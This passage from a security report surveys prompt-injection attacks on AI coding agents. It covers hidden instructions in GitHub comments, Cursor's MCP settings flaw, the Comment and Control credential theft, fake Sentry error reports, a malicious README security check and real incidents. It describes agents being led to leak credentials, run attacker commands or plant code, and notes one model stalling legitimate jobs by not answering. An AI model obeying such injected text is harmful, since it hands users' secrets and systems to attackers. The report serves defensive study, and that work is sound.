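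| Removing instruction files and other Markdown documents | 4 of 5 | 3 of 9 |
| The three measures above together | 4 of 5 | 2 of 9 |
| Reviewing changes only from trusted authors | 4 of 5 | 0 of 9 |

The setting for GitHub's credential had no downside in this test, so there is little reason not to use it. Restricting the agent's tools prevents credential theft but not misleading reviews, because the agent can overlook a problem without using any tools. Accepting only trusted authors stopped every attack, but it also excludes strangers, whose work most needs checking. The researchers reported the flaws to the providers before publishing, so some of the attacks may no longer work.

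### Hidden instructions on GitHub

GitInject used attacks that its researchers devised. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) searched about 142.7 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments for prompt injections written by other people. The data include every public issue and pull request from June to September 2026, and a partial archive going back to August 2025.

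They looked for text that GitHub doesn't display but that an agent receives, nearly all of it in HTML comments (notes in a page's source that browsers hide). About 4.9 million items contained some. Two language models in turn reduced these to 13,141 that seemed to address an AI agent. In 7,890 of those, the hidden text came entirely from the project's own template for new submissions, so the person who submitted the item hadn't written it. The researchers removed these and reviewed the remaining 5,251 by hand. They ended with 2,281 findings, or about 16 per million items:

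| Purpose of the hidden text | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinating or instructing a project's own agents | 1,519 | 67% |
| Steering what an agent writes, such as the language of its reviews | 374 | 16% |
| Restricting, identifying or trapping agents | 345 | 15% |
| Attacking somebody else's agent | 43 | 2% |

The second model had labelled 1,019 of the 5,251 items as attacks, but after a manual review the researchers agreed with only 32 of those labels. They found the other 11 attacks among items that the model had classed as harmless steering. A search for suspicious phrases also produced mostly false alarms, with 116 among its 123 matches. Many came from people discussing or testing prompt injection, which programmers often do. An automated count of attacks on GitHub could therefore be far too high.

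Attacks were rare, at about one in 3.3 million items, and didn't clearly increase over the four months. Eleven of the 43 attacks came from one account on one day. But the attackers chose their targets with some care. More than half of the attacks addressed a particular agent that the project ran, and 19 targeted projects owned by large technology companies. Nine named the agent's tools or outputs, which the attacker could have learned only by reading the project's setup.

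Nineteen attacks were meant to steal credentials or other secrets, 16 to use the agent for some other purpose, and eight to alter its verdict. One attack closely resembles the supplier's report. The owner of a small game has a coding agent build features that players ask for, and one request contained a hidden instruction to add a secret reward for the player who sent the request. If the agent complied, the harmful code would be part of the requested feature. The study doesn't report what the agent did.

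Nakibly and Babo estimated how well the 43 attacks would work by trying them all on five current models, with mock tools that took no real action. Four models never complied, though one of them, Claude Opus 5.5, gave no answer at all in 22 of the 43 tests, which would also have stopped the legitimate job. The fifth, GPT-5.6 Luna, a small and fast model, complied with eight attacks (19%), seven of which targeted agents that sort bug reports. Projects have good reason to choose a cheap model for a job that runs on every new report, so the weakest model may well read the most text from strangers. The test used simplified instructions and a single response from each model, so the 19% is only a rough guide.

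Developers' messages to their own agents are by far the largest group, and their rate grew fivefold between June and September. Some projects run several agents that use hidden comments as a shared notepad, for example to claim a task before another agent takes it. Anyone who can comment can post the same message. In ten projects, the researchers found 47 messages that recorded an approval, readiness to merge or a skipped check. An agent that acted on such a message without checking who wrote it would also accept one from a stranger. The researchers didn't test whether the projects check who wrote a message, and they saw no attacker copying a real one.

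Removing all HTML comments prevented the attacks in the test but would also break these projects' own arrangements. The researchers recommend removing hidden text only if an outsider wrote it. This rule uses a simple integrity label based on the author's account, which GitHub already records for each comment.

A hidden message can influence a working agent. One project asks any agent that fills in its pull request template to add the name of its tool and model, and in an example that the researchers examined, the agent complied with this harmless request. In November 2026, agents could still read 34 of the 43 attacks online, unchanged, including some in issues that the maintainers had closed.

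The study covers only hidden text, so it misses attacks written in plain view and those in source code or instruction files. The problem may be much worse elsewhere. Liu and colleagues cite a scan by the security company Snyk that found critical security problems in 13.4% of 3,984 publicly shared agent skills. An agent has less reason to be suspicious of a skill than of a bug report, because users install skills for the agent to follow.

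### Settings that the editor ran

*When Public Prompts Turn Into Local Shells* (Abu, August 2025) describes CurXecute, a flaw in Cursor. It involved the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to outside services such as chat and bug trackers. Cursor lists these connections in a settings file, and each entry can name a program to start. When a new entry appeared, Cursor started the program without asking. It also saved the agent's suggested changes to the file before the user accepted them, so rejecting a change didn't prevent the program from starting.

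According to Cursor's advisory, cited by SecurityWeek, the flaw was that Cursor did not require approval to create a sensitive file, and an attack also needed a successful prompt injection. Cursor accepted any new entry in the settings file as the user's choice. An attacker could exploit this with a message in a public chat channel if the user had connected Cursor to the channel and asked for a summary.

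Abu's company reported the problem on 7 July 2025, and Cursor's developers fixed the code the next day. Abu gives version 1.3 as the first fixed release, while Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-31649 · Cursor · Cursor* (2025) gives 1.3.9. The agent wrote the setting, but the editor itself ran what the setting named. Pillar later found the same pattern in Cursor with other files.

That December, the security researcher Ari Marzouk published more than 30 flaws under the name IDEsaster. According to The Hacker News (2025), he had found them over six months in products including Cursor, Windsurf, GitHub Copilot, Zed and Cline, and 24 had received CVE identifiers. The flaws combined prompt injection with legitimate features of the editors, and some led to data leaks rather than code execution. Marzouk said that several general types of attack had worked on every AI editor he tested, so one company's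 carelessness is unlikely to be the cause. The designers presumably assumed that a person would be using the editors' features.

Liu and colleagues describe two flaws that let code run by different routes. In CVE-2025-62222, text in a project could lead Copilot to change the editor's settings so that it could run commands without approval. In CVE-2025-65099, a project's settings file made Claude Code run a program before the user had said whether she trusted the project. The first flaw depends on the model following an injection, but the second does not involve the model at all and is closer to the cases that Datadog Security Labs found. Counting both as prompt injection would wrongly suggest that a better model could fix both.

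### Commands that the agent wrote

Aonan Guan and two researchers from Johns Hopkins University published an attack called Comment and Control in April 2026. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, it affected three agents that run in GitHub's build system: Anthropic's security reviewer, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. All three read text that outsiders had written in pull requests or issues. The text led them to run commands that found credentials and to post the results on GitHub, where the attacker could read them. Someone on the project first had to assign the issue to Copilot, but that person could not see the hostile part of it.

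The agents trusted outsiders' text too much, but Guan thinks the more basic mistake was to keep powerful tools and valuable credentials in the same place as that text. None of the vendors' responses separated them. Anthropic rated the flaw critical and blocked one command that the demonstration had used. Google added warnings to the agent's instructions. GitHub paid a reward but called the problem a known limitation of its design. Blocking one command leaves attackers free to try others. Guan hadn't attempted a complete bypass of Anthropic's change, but he expected the attack to work with different text.

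According to Guan's post, reproduced in ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), Anthropic said that its reviewer "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". That answer is partly reasonable, since a project that uses the reviewer only on its own staff's changes is in less danger. But a tool that reviews code for security problems will seem most useful to maintainers who receive code from strangers, and they may not know about the limitation.

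eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* lists three more flaws presented at the security conference in August, one each in Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex. The Claude Code flaw let injected text run code and steal credentials, and Anthropic released several patches for it. The Gemini CLI flaw was a way around the tool's restrictions on running commands. Google, which had rated it at the maximum severity of 10, changed how the agent decides what to trust when nobody is there to answer a prompt. In Codex, an injection could persist by changing AGENTS.md. OpenAI strengthened its own projects' workflows and now documents that file as untrusted, which is how Bouras and colleagues classify it.

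Another case involves Sentry, a service that collects error reports from running software. Websites must be able to send it reports, so the key for sending them is public by design. In *agentjacking*, which the company Tenet Security disclosed in June 2026, an attacker uses that key to send a false error report containing what looks like Sentry's own advice on fixing the problem. Muncaster (2026), in *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, explains that when a developer asks an agent to deal with outstanding errors, the agent reads the advice and carries it out with the developer's privileges.

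Tenet reported that the attack succeeded in 85% of cases across Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, even when the agents had been told to ignore untrusted data. It confirmed the attack against more than 100 real targets and found 2,388 organisations with usable public keys. An attacker could send a report to any of these organisations, but not all of them will have an agent that reads it. Tenet sells security for AI agents, so it has a reason to present the danger as large. Still, tests on real targets are better evidence than tests on a laboratory copy, and the agent clearly cannot check whether a report came from a genuine failure.

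In this case the agent carried out instructions that the attacker had supplied, whereas in AIShellJack it often composed the command from a description. A taint test that looks for copied text would have a good chance of recognising the attacker's instructions, provided the harness labelled error reports as untrusted. Muncaster mentions no fix, and Sentry can't simply make the key secret, because browsers need it to send reports.

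### A program that was already there

In July 2026, the AI Now Institute, a research organisation that is critical of the AI industry, demonstrated an attack called Friendly Fire. Its *Exploit Brief* describes how Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf added a malicious program to a copy of an ordinary Python library. The library's README file recommended a security check that would start the program. They then asked Claude Code and Codex to test the library's security. Both agents ran the check, although Claude Code was using auto mode and Codex was using Auto-review. The Hacker News (2026) observed that the attack uses the agent's job of finding such threats to harm the user.

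The researchers designed the attack for Claude Code, where it worked with Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8. It also worked without changes on Codex with GPT-5.5. Both agents inspected the program before running it, but files that made it look harmless misled them. They trusted the project's own description of the program, and nothing outside the model established where the program had come from or limited it to what a security check needs.

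The agent wrote at most a short command to start the check. The harmful code was someone else's and was there before the session began, so the user would have learned little about it from tracking what influenced the agent's writing. Auto mode's reviewer would not flag the request as suspicious either, because a user who asks for a security test might want the project's security check to run. The demonstration confirms Willison's worry about malicious code that looks like a normal step in testing a project, but it doesn't show how often the reviewers would miss such code.

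AI Now Institute concludes that nobody should use an agent that reads untrusted data and can run arbitrary code, and that neither changes to the model nor human oversight will fix this. The demonstration alone can't support such a broad conclusion, because Milanov and Khlaaf didn't try to break out of a sandbox. They reasonably cite earlier flaws in Claude Code's sandbox as a reason not to depend on sandboxes, but a program confined to a disposable machine with no credentials would still have had much less to steal. Their results are a strong argument against examining a suspicious library on a computer that holds anything valuable.

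### Attacks outside the laboratory

Outsiders do alter software that other people trust. AI Now Institute cites the Megalodon attack of May 2026, which affected more than 5,500 GitHub repositories. An agent working on one of those projects could have read hostile text or run hostile code, even though its user had good reason to trust the project. But a person who downloaded the same project would have faced much of the same danger, and the number of repositories doesn't show how many agents followed hostile instructions.

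Attacks can also come from a project's own maintainer. In the same month, the maintainer of jqwik, a tool for testing Java programs, added text telling AI agents to delete the tests and code that used it. According to the brief, Claude Code noticed the instruction and stopped, but other agents did not. To comply, an agent would only have had to write and run a command that deleted the files. This was a real attempt to harm the tool's users, and its success seems to have depended on which agent they used, though the episode doesn't show that anyone lost work.

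Cline makes a coding agent. On 17 February 2026, somebody published an unauthorised version of its command-line tool on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. Isbarov and colleagues, citing a post-mortem by Cline's Saoud Rizwan, describe an attack that began with prompt injection in a build system, then tampered with stored build files and stole credentials. By this account, an attack on an agent helped cause real damage to a company and put its users at risk.

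To get anything from the build system, the attacker needed the agent there to act on injected text, probably by running a command. The people who later installed the unauthorised version ran a different piece of code, a package that somebody else had prepared, and their own agents didn't have to write anything or even be running. For them it was an ordinary supply-chain attack, although it had started with an AI agent.

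None of these attacks is a confirmed case in which an agent read hostile text, wrote a harmful script like analyse.py, ran it and caused a loss. The tests suggest that this could happen, especially with older or smaller models and with text in instruction files. How often it has happened is much harder to say, because the public record depends on what researchers choose to examine and what companies choose to publish. Researchers have studied Cursor, Claude Code and Codex closely, but a less popular agent may have no published flaws only because nobody has examined it. Vendors also differ in what they record. Cursor's CurXecute has a CVE identifier, but Claw Times, relaying The Register, reported that none of the three vendors affected by Comment and Control issued a CVE or a public advisory for it, so comparing the products by CVE count would miss those three flaws.

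A victim also has to notice the attack. Tenet says that ordinary security software wouldn't detect agentjacking, because an approved program is running the commands for an authorised user. A harmful generated script would be even harder to recognise afterwards, and the agent may have deleted it when the task was done. To establish what happened, the victim would need the script, a record of everything in the agent's context when it wrote the script, and a reason to investigate. A company that found only a missing file or a stolen password might reasonably blame an employee's mistake or ordinary malware.
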